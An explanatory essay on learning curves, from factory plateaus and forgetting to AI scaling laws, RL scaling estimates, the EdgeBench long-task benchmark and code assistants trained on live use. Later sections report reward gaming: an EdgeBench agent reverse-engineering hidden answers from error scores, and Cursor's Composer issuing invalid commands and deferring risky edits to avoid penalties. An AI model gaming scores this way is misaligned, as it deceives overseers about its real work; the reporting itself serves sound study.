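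Other records show no plateau. Hirschmann plotted the labour needed to refine a barrel of oil in the United States since 1860 and found a fairly regular decline. Solar panels, memory chips and transistors also kept getting cheaper through many doublings of output.

A curve can also look flat because each doubling takes longer. Hirschmann mentions one worker who assembled 16 million candy boxes over 16 years and was still following a learning curve at the end. At a constant pace, the last doubling took eight of those years. On an 80% curve, the worker's time per box would have fallen by about 0.2% a month during that doubling, too little to notice from one month to the next. The vehicle line is different because its hours stayed flat while output more than doubled.

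The plateaus mostly appear in single products or processes, while the longest declines appear in whole industries that changed their products and equipment many times. Single-product plateaus have at least four causes, which would affect a fleet of AI instances to different degrees.

### The part of a job that stays the same

In 1957 J. R. de Jong proposed a version of the learning curve in which practice shortens only part of a job:

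cost of unit Q = C₁ × [M + (1 − M) × Q^(−b)]

M is the share of the first unit's cost that practice cannot reduce, such as the part due to a machine's running time. As Q grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the cost approaches M × C₁. If M is 25%, the cost can never fall below a quarter of its starting value, so the gain cannot exceed fourfold.

The table shows how many times cheaper a unit becomes when the rest of the job follows an 80% curve.

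| Fixed share of the first unit | After 10 units | After 1,000 units | After 1,000,000 units | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.1 | 9.2 | 85 | none |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.5 | 46 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 6.5 | 16 | 20 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4 |

A small fixed part is nearly invisible at first. The costs in the first two rows are indistinguishable after ten units but differ almost twofold after a million.

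Factory data support De Jong's idea only in part. According to Hirschmann, aircraft work that is three quarters assembly and one quarter machining follows an 80% curve. Work that is half machining follows an 85% curve, and work that is three quarters machining follows a 90% curve. Extending the straight line through these figures would give a saving of 25% per doubling for pure assembly and 5% for pure machining. Machine work therefore still improves, though slowly, because engineers alter the machines. This means M is constant only while the method stays the same. Hirschmann found that a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol, also followed a 90% curve as staff removed one bottleneck after another.

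In AI work, the fixed part is mostly time spent waiting for people or the physical world. Suppose a consulting project takes 100 days, 25 of them spent waiting for the client's answers, a board's approval and a trial in one shop. Even if the AI instances did everything else instantly, the project would still take 25 days. Its cost could fall much further, because an instance can work on other projects while it waits.

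The cost has a floor if the fixed part is work that a person must be paid to do. If a human partner must check and sign every report, and this work is 25% of the original cost, then the cost at the consulting firm with a million instances falls to 38% of its starting level after a year instead of 18%. After ten years it falls to 31% instead of 8.4%, and the partner's time makes up four fifths of the remaining cost. The firm would then gain more from shortening the review than from any amount of further learning by the instances.

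This limit would probably constrain an AI fleet more than a factory. A manufacturer can redesign its own machines, whereas the waiting time in consulting, medicine or construction depends on clients, regulators and materials. Programming involves less waiting because software tests run in seconds, so a fleet could improve further there before it reached the floor.

### A measure that runs out

An accuracy score cannot exceed 100%, so it must flatten near the top even when learning continues. Suppose a fleet makes mistakes on 10% of jobs, and each doubling of experience removes 20% of the mistakes. Ten doublings raise its accuracy from 90% to 98.9%, and ten more raise it to 99.9%. The second ten look like a plateau on a chart of accuracy, although they remove the same share of the remaining mistakes as the first ten. The log-sigmoid curves that researchers fit to some AI scores have this kind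 of ceiling in their formula. Novikov notes that the choice of scale can also turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one, when each action is marked simply as right or wrong with an arbitrary cut-off for error.

Sometimes, however, the floor on mistakes is real. Novikov reports that in most machine learning problems the error after D examples is roughly

error = x∞ + A × D^(−α)

where A and α (alpha) are constants and x∞ is an error rate that more examples cannot reduce. Part of this floor comes from the situations themselves. If 8% of the loan applicants with identical files go on to default, no lender who sees only the file can tell which ones they will be. The rest comes from the model, which may be unable to represent the best rule however many examples it sees.

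Floors like this can mislead a forecaster. If a fleet has an initial error of 25% and a floor of 5%, and the part above the floor shrinks by 20% with each doubling of jobs, its error is 7.2% after 1,000 jobs and 6.7% after 2,000, a fall of 6%. Someone who extended that 6% fall per doubling to a million jobs would predict an error of 3.9%, which is below the floor. The actual error would be 5.2%.

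This cause would limit a fleet in work that depends on predicting people or markets. It matters much less where a correct answer exists and the instance has everything it needs to find it, as in much of mathematics. A fleet could also lower the floor by collecting better information, for instance by asking each loan applicant one more question. Cost and speed may still improve a lot after accuracy has stopped improving.

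### Knowledge that fades or goes out of date

Wright's formula counts every past unit equally, as though nobody ever forgot anything. Suppose instead that a learner loses a constant share δ (delta) of its experience every year. If E is its stock of experience and W the amount of work it does in a year, then

yearly change in E = W − δ × E

At first the stock is small, so the losses are small and the stock grows. As it grows, the losses grow with it, until they cancel out the year's new experience. The stock then stays at

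E = W / δ

The stock of a fleet of constant size therefore settles at W/δ, the fleet's rate of work W divided by the forgetting rate δ. On a learning curve the cost depends on the stock, so the cost settles too. If the stock starts at E₀, then after t years it is W/δ + (E₀ − W/δ) × e^(−δt).

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated this loss for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. The plant kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next, a loss of 39%. As a continuous rate, that is a δ of 0.49. A plant that forgets at this rate can draw on at most about two years' worth (1/0.49) of its own production, however long it has been running.

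The table applies several rates of loss to the consulting firm, which has a million instances, an 80% learning curve and a starting stock of 20,000 worker-years. The half-life is the time it takes for half of an old stock of lessons to lose its value.

| Half-life of a lesson | Stock at the plateau, in years of the fleet's work | Time to build 95% of that stock | Cost at the plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
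| 3 months | 0.4 | 1.1 years | 24% |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4.3 years | 16% |
| 1.4 years (Benkard's rate) | 2.0 | 6.1 years | 14% |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 22 years | 9.3% |

Forgetting has little effect on the fleet's costs in the first year. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, cost after twelve months is 19% of its starting value, compared with 18% without forgetting. The gap is larger by year ten, when cost is down to 8.4% without forgetting but stays at 14% with it.

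Doubling the fleet doubles the stock at the plateau, which lowers the cost by another 20%, but only once. A fleet that keeps doubling every year has no plateau, because its stock eventually doubles every year too. Its cost is then about 19% higher than with perfect memory, but falls at the same rate. If the laboratory halved the fleet, half the stock would eventually fade and the cost would rise by 25%.

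In late 1944, the labour per bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant rose by 39% in four months. Hirschmann attributes such rises to the end of a contract, when managers move workers to other lines and the closing-out work becomes inefficient. This is a likelier explanation than forgetting, because at Benkard's rate of forgetting, labour per bomber would have risen by only about 8% on the curve that Mishina fitted, even if the plant had built nothing in those months.

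How fast an organisation forgets depends on where it keeps its knowledge. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from a car assembly plant and found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. They found this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Knowledge stored in such systems remains when an employee leaves.

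An AI fleet should lose less knowledge through staff turnover than an aircraft plant does, since a laboratory can keep model weights and records indefinitely. It can still lose old lessons when it merges new ones into the same weights, through the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. Stored lessons can also go out of date, as a tax adviser's do when the law changes or a programmer's do when a software library changes. The fleet's own work may shorten the half-life of its lessons if competitors respond to strategies that a million instances have all adopted. Lessons in geometry, however, never expire. So this cause would limit a fleet in some occupations and hardly at all in others, and a firm can estimate the half-life of its lessons from its own records.

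### When people stop trying

Many plateaus in industry seem to begin when somebody decides that the work is good enough, an attitude Hirschmann calls "ceiling psychology". In one of his cases, the costs of an aircraft company's subcontractor fell and then levelled off, as the subcontractor had expected. The aircraft company insisted that costs could fall further and sent a team to show how. Costs then fell along the curve that the aircraft company had expected from the beginning.

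In another case, a new machine began at less than half its rated capacity and took about four weeks to reach the full rate. The engineers were about to move on when a consultant noticed that the improvement still looked like a learning curve. The company kept them on the job, and four months later the machine was producing three times its rated output.

A firm may also stop trying to improve for financial reasons. The Boston Consulting Group, which promoted a broader version of Wright's law to managers in the 1970s, observes in *The Experience Curve* that costs do not fall as expected when a firm approves only high-return investments. McCarthy adds that managers may press less hard for efficiency once a product meets its quality standards.

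A sensible firm can produce a plateau by stopping its tests of new methods when more tests would no longer pay for themselves. For example, a firm might do 10,000 jobs a year at $100 each and have already run 1,000 tests at $10 a test, with each doubling of the number of tests cutting the cost of a job by 20%. The next 1,000 tests cost $10,000 and save $200,000 a year. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the one before and saves 20% less. If tests must pay for themselves within a year, the firm stops after four doublings, when a job costs $41. If they must pay for themselves within three months, it stops after two, when a job costs $64.

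With 10 million jobs a year, the same firm would go through eleven doublings and reach $8.59. A saving is worth more when it applies to more jobs, so the point at which it pays to stop depends on the volume of work. On common tasks, a large fleet would therefore have reason to keep improving long after any human firm had stopped. Its progress also would not depend on the morale of workers who believe no more progress is possible. The people who run the laboratory could still make the subcontractor's mistake, though, and they have to divide their computing power between learning and serving customers. Tasks with few customers would plateau early, including most of the rare situations in the long tail.

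### New methods start new curves

A plateau often ends when a new method replaces the old one. Hirschmann describes how, when an aircraft line changes models, the labour per airplane returns to roughly the level of the first airplane of the previous type, then begins to fall again. Engineers called this bump in the graph a "scallop". Individual learners show something similar. In 1899 Bryan and Harter found plateaus in people learning telegraphic code. Novikov describes these as periods when the learner's speed did not rise but the skill was changing, from letters to words and from words to phrases.

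A hypothetical firm goes through four methods in turn. Each starts 25% above the previous method's plateau, falls to half that plateau and then stops improving. The firm uses each method for ten times as many jobs as the one before.

| Method | Jobs done with it | Cost at the start | Cost at its plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 25 | 10 |
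| 4 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 5 |

Plotting only the cost at the end of each method gives a straight line on log-log paper, with a saving of about 19% per doubling. That is almost a standard aircraft curve, even though every method reached a plateau. The slope depends on when the new methods arrived. If the firm had switched after every 1,000 jobs, the cost would have halved with each additional 1,000 jobs, far faster than any power law. If a new method had arrived every two years whatever the firm did, the cost would have halved every two years, as in Moore's law. Plateaus within each method, combined with gains from new methods, are one way to reconcile a flat vehicle line with a century of falling labour in oil refining.

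The first jobs with a new method cost more than the last jobs with the old one, so switching too often is expensive. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, model a factory starting up production, in which each process change destroys some of what the staff know. They show that delaying a change can be best even when the change itself is free. Hirschmann describes an aircraft plant where costs were not falling. Whenever the government required a design change, the plant's engineers added improvements of their own, reasoning that the interruption would happen anyway. The general manager moved 15% of the design and tool engineers to another contract, then did so twice more. The extra changes became rarer, and costs began to fall along the expected path.

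AI laboratories change models far more often than aircraft makers change airplanes. Suppose a laboratory replaces its model every four months, and each new model starts at the beginning of the consulting firm's learning curve. With a million instances, each model's cost falls to 25% of the human staff's by the end of its four months. That low point would stay at 25% with every replacement, unless the laboratory passed lessons on from one model to the next or the newer models were better to begin with. If each new model halved the cost at every level of experience, the low points of the first three models would be 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. All of the improvement from one low point to the next would come from the laboratory's research, although it would look like steady learning from deployment.

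## What learning curves have been measured in AI systems?

Researchers have measured many learning curves for AI models, nearly all during training or within a single long task. The horizontal axis is the amount of text or computation for language models that learn from text, usually computation for models that learn from scored attempts, and hours for agents working on one task. None of these curves plots performance against the number of jobs done by many deployed instances that share their lessons, so they bear on pooled learning only by analogy.

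### Learning from text

A language model learns from text by predicting the next token. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.01 to about 99%.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation spent on training, over several orders of magnitude. Each doubling therefore removes about the same percentage of the loss, as on Wright's curve. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Kaplan's team advised laboratories with larger budgets to grow the model faster than the data, but Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the two should grow at the same pace. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement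 Learning Scaling Laws*, point out that neither team tested its predictions beyond the scales it had fitted. Researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek ran such a test in 2024.

Customers care whether an answer is right, and the chance of a right answer can follow an S-curve even when the loss follows a perfect power law. If an answer is 50 tokens long, every token must be correct, and the loss on each token is L, then the chance of a right answer is e^(−50L). Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computation halves the loss.

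| Training computation | Loss per token | Chance that all 50 tokens are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.0125 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 0.0031 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 92% |

The loss halves in every row. Accuracy barely moves at first, gains 20 to 25 points per row in the middle, and then flattens. The last column alone could wrongly suggest that the model acquired a new ability around 100 units of computation and ran out of things to learn after 100,000.

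In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found this form in real models at Apple. When they fixed the ratio of training tokens to model parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law. The table has the same form, since the logarithm of its last column halves from row to row.

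Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found the same form in tests where a model makes many attempts at each problem and needs only one to be correct, with the number of attempts in place of computation. The form arises in these tests from averaging over problems, as in Bay and Yearick's analysis.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the benchmark score a laboratory can hope to reach with a given amount of training computation. They used about 5,000 existing measurements and 2,000 new ones, and fitted a saturating S-curve to the scores near the top of the range at each level of computation. They chose the S-shape in advance, so the fit does little to test it against other shapes. The fit also has the same problem as the industrial records, because it compares models from different years, and those with more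 computation were often better in other ways too.

The power law for text lasted through many doublings, which is encouraging for how long a fleet's gains might continue. But the models learned from text that others wrote, which contains no feedback on the models' own attempts. The laws also assume a fixed way of choosing the text, and selecting the most useful examples might give a steeper curve.

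### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) is closer to learning on the job. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Laboratories use RL to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much extra computation a given gain in performance requires. He relied mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against computation on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each covered about a hundredfold range. A hundredfold increase in inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase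 in computation for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL computation, compared with 100 times as much inference. Ord checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or 4.7 per doubling. Over this range, RL followed the logarithmic curve described earlier, in which each doubling adds a fixed number of points.

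He then compared RL with pre-training, the initial training on text. Each step from one GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4, took about 100 times as much pre-training computation. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step through inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference computation. If RL needs the square of the inference factor, matching the same step through RL would take about a million times as much RL computation.

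Until 2025, RL seemed to offer gains for little extra computation because it started from almost nothing. When RL uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A launch chart for Grok 4, released in July 2025, suggested that its maker xAI had reached that point, and Ord concluded that RL would soon stop offering gains for so little computation. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of his essays, he described all such gains as steady progress that requires exponentially increasing inputs. He also expected appreciable slowing from 2027 and said that RL improves only abilities whose results can be verified. Much of a consultant's work cannot be verified in this way.

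Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, disputes the 10,000-fold figure in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It argues that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the axis, and that a better training method can change the slope. In one experiment it cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100 and his million to 1,000. Epoch AI accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra thinking is often cheaper than extra RL. But it adds that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so today's cost of long answers may not last.

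Ord's figure is therefore a rough reading of one company's charts. The straight line over a 10,000-fold range is better supported than its exact slope, but it doesn't show what happens beyond that range.

### An S-curve or a straight line?

The experiment that Epoch AI cites comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time (GPU-hours), mostly on RL for a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

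gain so far ÷ largest possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL computation used so far, and C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 1, reaching nine tenths of the gain takes 81 times as much computation as reaching one tenth, and with B = 2 it takes nine times as much. In one set of comparisons, the paper's own recipe had a B of about 2.

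This is a log-sigmoid curve. Well below C_mid, the gain grows roughly as C^B. Well above it, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as C^(−B), so each doubling of C removes a fixed percentage of it. For large C, the curve is therefore approximately a Wright curve plus a floor, much like De Jong's formula with its fixed part. Khatri and colleagues preferred the log-sigmoid to an ordinary power law because its fits were more stable.

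The formula was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and used to predict the next 50,000. The model followed the prediction closely. This is good evidence that the recipe behaves predictably, but the test covered only one further doubling. For a larger model, the formula was fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and used to predict up to 45,000, about one and a half doublings.

The ceiling depended on the method. Using higher numerical precision for the model's final calculations raised the estimated ceiling of an early version from a 52% pass rate to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better on small budgets did worse on large ones. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter one after a sixth of the computation. The plateau in a fitted curve therefore applies only to a particular model and method, just as a factory's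 plateau applies to a particular production process.

The study doesn't measure learning from new work either, whereas a fleet of consultants would keep meeting new clients. The study's runs went through the same set of about 53,000 problems several times, so additional computation meant more practice with familiar problems. This repetition may explain some of the levelling off, though Khatri and colleagues did not isolate its effect.

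Between a quarter and three quarters of the total gain, the S-curve (a log-sigmoid) differs from a straight line on a logarithmic axis by less than 1% of that gain. With B = 1, this stretch covers a ninefold range of computation. At ten times C_mid, the extended line gives slightly more than the total gain, while the S-curve has reached 91% of it.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that most of its RL runs covered only the early, unsaturated part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and a curve with a ceiling to the training results of a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted the measured range well, whether the horizontal axis was GPU-hours or training steps. Ord's straight line is therefore compatible with a ceiling, but none of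 these runs shows how far away that ceiling is for a laboratory's largest models.

Pre-training on text also affects how much a model gains from practice. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99 that strengthened with more RL. This suggests that how much a fleet gains from the same experience could depend heavily on its starting model. The consulting calculations leave this out because they start every instance at the same level as the firm's staff.

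Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied agents that learn two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, from scratch. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, because points in a game don't track learning smoothly, so the researchers rated the agents with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. In each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a test level won that level, and the win rates determined the ratings. The best achievable rating rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation, 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the computation would win on about 80% of the levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. Forecasts from small runs remained accurate with 10 and 100 times as much computation.

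If an Elo rating rises in proportion to log C, the odds of winning rise as a power of C. In Starpilot the exponent is about 0.60, so each doubling of computation multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Plotted against log C, average game scores, Elo ratings and odds would give three different curves for the same agents, and only the Elo curve would be a straight line.

Computation is also a poor stand-in for experience. In Starpilot, the best way to use ten times the computation was to train a network that took about 2.8 times as much computation to run on about 3.6 times as much play. Only the added play corresponds to cumulative output in Wright's sense. Khatri and colleagues kept their model fixed, so their curve comes closer to measuring practice alone.

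Craftax also broke the pattern in one place, where the best network size temporarily shrank as computation grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to "ray interference", in which progress on one part of a task holds back progress on another. They argue that no scaling law holds for every possible environment. If they are right, we can't assume that a learning rate measured on a game or a mathematics test applies to consulting or medicine.

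### Twelve hours on one task

In July 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released *EdgeBench*, a test by its AI research group, Seed, of how AI agents learn while they work. It has 134 tasks in science and machine learning, software, professional work, optimisation, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It submits attempts, gets back scores, error messages or hints, and tries again. On the tasks where the team recorded human effort, experts needed 57 hours on average and 320 at most.

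The weights of the model never change. Whatever the agent learns stays in its context, the text that the model can read at once, and in its files. The team ran each model three times on every task, which gives 402 curves per model, and collected about 38,000 hours of interaction in all. Single curves were jagged. Some rose steadily, some gained quickly and then stopped, and some stayed flat for hours before a breakthrough. The average over all the tasks was smooth, and a log-sigmoid fitted it with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit:

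score after t hours = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β (beta) is the steepness. The formula is the one Khatri and colleagues used, with hours in place of computation and a starting score of zero.

The table gives the average scores, out of 100, of three of the five models that ran the full benchmark. The last column is a rough hand fit to the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.82 hours and β = 1.

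| Hours of work | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hand fit to Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 31.0 | 51.5 |

Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points going from two to four hours and 4.1 points going from four to eight. On a logarithmic curve, the two gains would have been equal. On the curve fitted by hand, another 12 hours would add 1.7 points, and no amount of extra time would add more than 3.5.

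The team compared the log-sigmoid with other formulas. Its fitting error was 0.390, against 0.717 for a straight line in log time, by far the worst fit. Other S-curves did almost as well, so the data don't show which S-curve is right. The R² is also less impressive than it sounds, because each curve records the best score so far, which can never fall, and averaging 402 of them removes most of the irregularity. A formula with three adjustable numbers should fit such a curve closely if it has roughly the right shape.

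### Why the average might follow a log-sigmoid

The team chose the log-sigmoid because they could derive it from a model of how work progresses. A task consists of many small pieces of credit, and solving some makes others reachable. In software, for example, a program has to run before anyone can debug it. Progress therefore needs both solved pieces to build on and unsolved ones to reach. If every part of the task connects about equally well to every other, progress is proportional to x × (1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned.

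The second step explains why time enters as a logarithm. Suppose that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor, while the agent searches at a constant speed. The difficulty it can reach then grows with log t, and the two steps together give

dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The solution is the log-sigmoid. The score on a single task with a few large pieces of credit can still jump, but averaging over many tasks smooths this out.

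The derivation depends on conditions that nobody has checked directly. A task with a bottleneck that the agent must pass before anything else counts would not have equally connected parts. The average of many S-curves is a log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. The team acknowledges these limits and describes the derivation as one mechanism that would be sufficient to produce the curve. The data do not rule out close alternatives, so the team's preference for the log-sigmoid rests on that mechanism.

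With β = 1, as in the hand fit, the share of the ceiling still missing after t hours is 1 / (1 + t/t_mid). The cost of the cheapest method found in Muth's random search follows the same expression, as does the average over exponential learners. An agent that only tried things at random would also fit the formula, so the curve alone does not establish that agents learn.

### Did the agents learn or just get further?

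The team separately tested whether repeated luck could explain the long run's score, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. They compared a continuous 12-hour run with the best of six independent two-hour attempts, erasing everything between attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of six averaged 36.1, so repeated luck does not account for the long run's whole score.

This comparison is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the restarted agent lost its unfinished work along with its experience. One long attempt can produce a better result than the best of several short ones even if the agent learns nothing along the way. A fairer test would let each new attempt keep either the files or the history of what had failed, but not both.

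A smaller experiment in the same study comes close to that. On 14 tasks, the team compared one continuing session with a loop that started a new session at least every two hours on the same files. Each new session read a running file of notes and added to it. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 with the continuing session and 43.4 with the loop, and GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 and 27.6. Each setup did better on some tasks, sometimes by 20 points or more, but average scores were no lower when a new session took over with only files and notes. This counts somewhat against Patel's saxophone analogy, at least within one task, where the notes concern the same problem and the new session can inspect the half-finished work.

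One example of learning within a task is a 12-hour run in which GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from raw detector data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 247 scored attempts. Of the 224 attempts that the agent itself chose to submit, 27 improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. If the attempts had been independent draws, about six of the 224 would have set a record. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent worked out that its model of the two colliding black holes was the main source of error and then concentrated on that part.

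Agents can also learn to raise their scores without getting better at the task. While building the benchmark, the team found that one agent had used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers of a fluid-dynamics task from its error scores. It scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best physics-based attempt scored 0.165. Another agent, playing a game, found that more random play raised its chance of one lucky high score. Its best result was 1,501 and its average was 484. The team revised or excluded the affected tasks and limited the feedback. A fleet rewarded for results would have the same incentive, and if its instances pooled their lessons, one instance's trick would spread to all of them.

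Agents also stalled in the long runs of Wang and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues. Mang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with strong human programmers in long coding contests where both could try, observe and revise. The agents levelled off while the humans kept improving, which suggests that the levelling off is partly a limit of the agents and not only of the tasks.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

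ByteDance Seed also reports that agents are learning faster with each generation. To separate learning from prior knowledge, the team picked 18 tasks on which successive models scored about the same at the first attempt, with an average of 6.9. It defined learning speed as the number of points a model gained in two hours. This speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A line fitted through the two leading models at each date shows learning speed doubling about every three months.

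Newer models also improved their results with a larger share of their submissions, so they were not simply submitting more often, which supports the team's reading. But a more capable model would get more done in two hours even if it learned no better from feedback. The models' similar first attempts don't rule out this explanation, because strong and weak models may score about the same on their first try at a hard task.

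The trend cannot last long on this scale. Scores stop at 100, so a model that starts near 7 can gain at most about 93 points. If it gained 12 points in two hours, it could double that gain fewer than three times. The fit also covers less than a year of releases and only a few leading models.

The curve also plots speed against calendar time. The speed rises because laboratories release better models, and no single model gets faster at learning as it works.

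ByteDance Seed has published 51 of the tasks and its evaluation software, so other groups can check the results. No independent team seems to have repeated the measurements yet, and the main criticisms so far are limitations ByteDance Seed itself lists.

Each EdgeBench run starts with nothing learned from the other 133 tasks, and the three runs on each task share nothing with each other. A laboratory could use the benchmark to test pooled learning by passing on what instances learned from finished tasks to instances starting related ones. It would then plot first-attempt scores against the number of finished tasks.

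## What has happened when products learned from their users?

Companies have trained code assistants, self-driving cars, search engines and sales forecasts on records of how those products were used, pooled across many users. Benchmarks such as EdgeBench do not test this kind of pooling. These products are the closest existing cases to a fleet of AI instances that learns on the job, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

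### Code assistants that train on live use

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trained it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

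0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected. If programmers had accepted a quarter of the old model's suggestions, the new model would have shown them 28% fewer unwanted ones.

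The training method needs suggestions made by the current version of the model, so old records lose much of their value after each update. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. Each step could draw on 25 to 33 million requests. Ten times as many users would make each step more accurate but wouldn't add steps. Past the critical batch size, extra requests would help very little.

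In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its agent model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. In a test comparing versions on live users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

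These gains are small. On an 80% curve, a 3.13% reduction corresponds to about a seventh of a doubling of experience. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how much use separated the two versions, so nobody can calculate a learning rate from these gains.

Composer also learned to earn higher rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behavior is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who want their work done will complain. But Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

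Cursor gives live use little credit in its later releases. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) attributes the model's improvement to more training, harder practice environments and new methods, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account, finds that Composer 2.5 rivals GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, but it compares whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of live use.

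Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of programmers' interactions with code and agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gives no separate figure for what this data contributed. It does describe a form of diminishing returns, because a model stops learning from tasks once it can do them, and many of the new tasks had to be too hard for the best models. The model scored 62% on the DeepSWE programming test, according to a chart in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 55.8% but behind GPT-5.5 at 64.3% and Anthropic's Fable at 66.1%.

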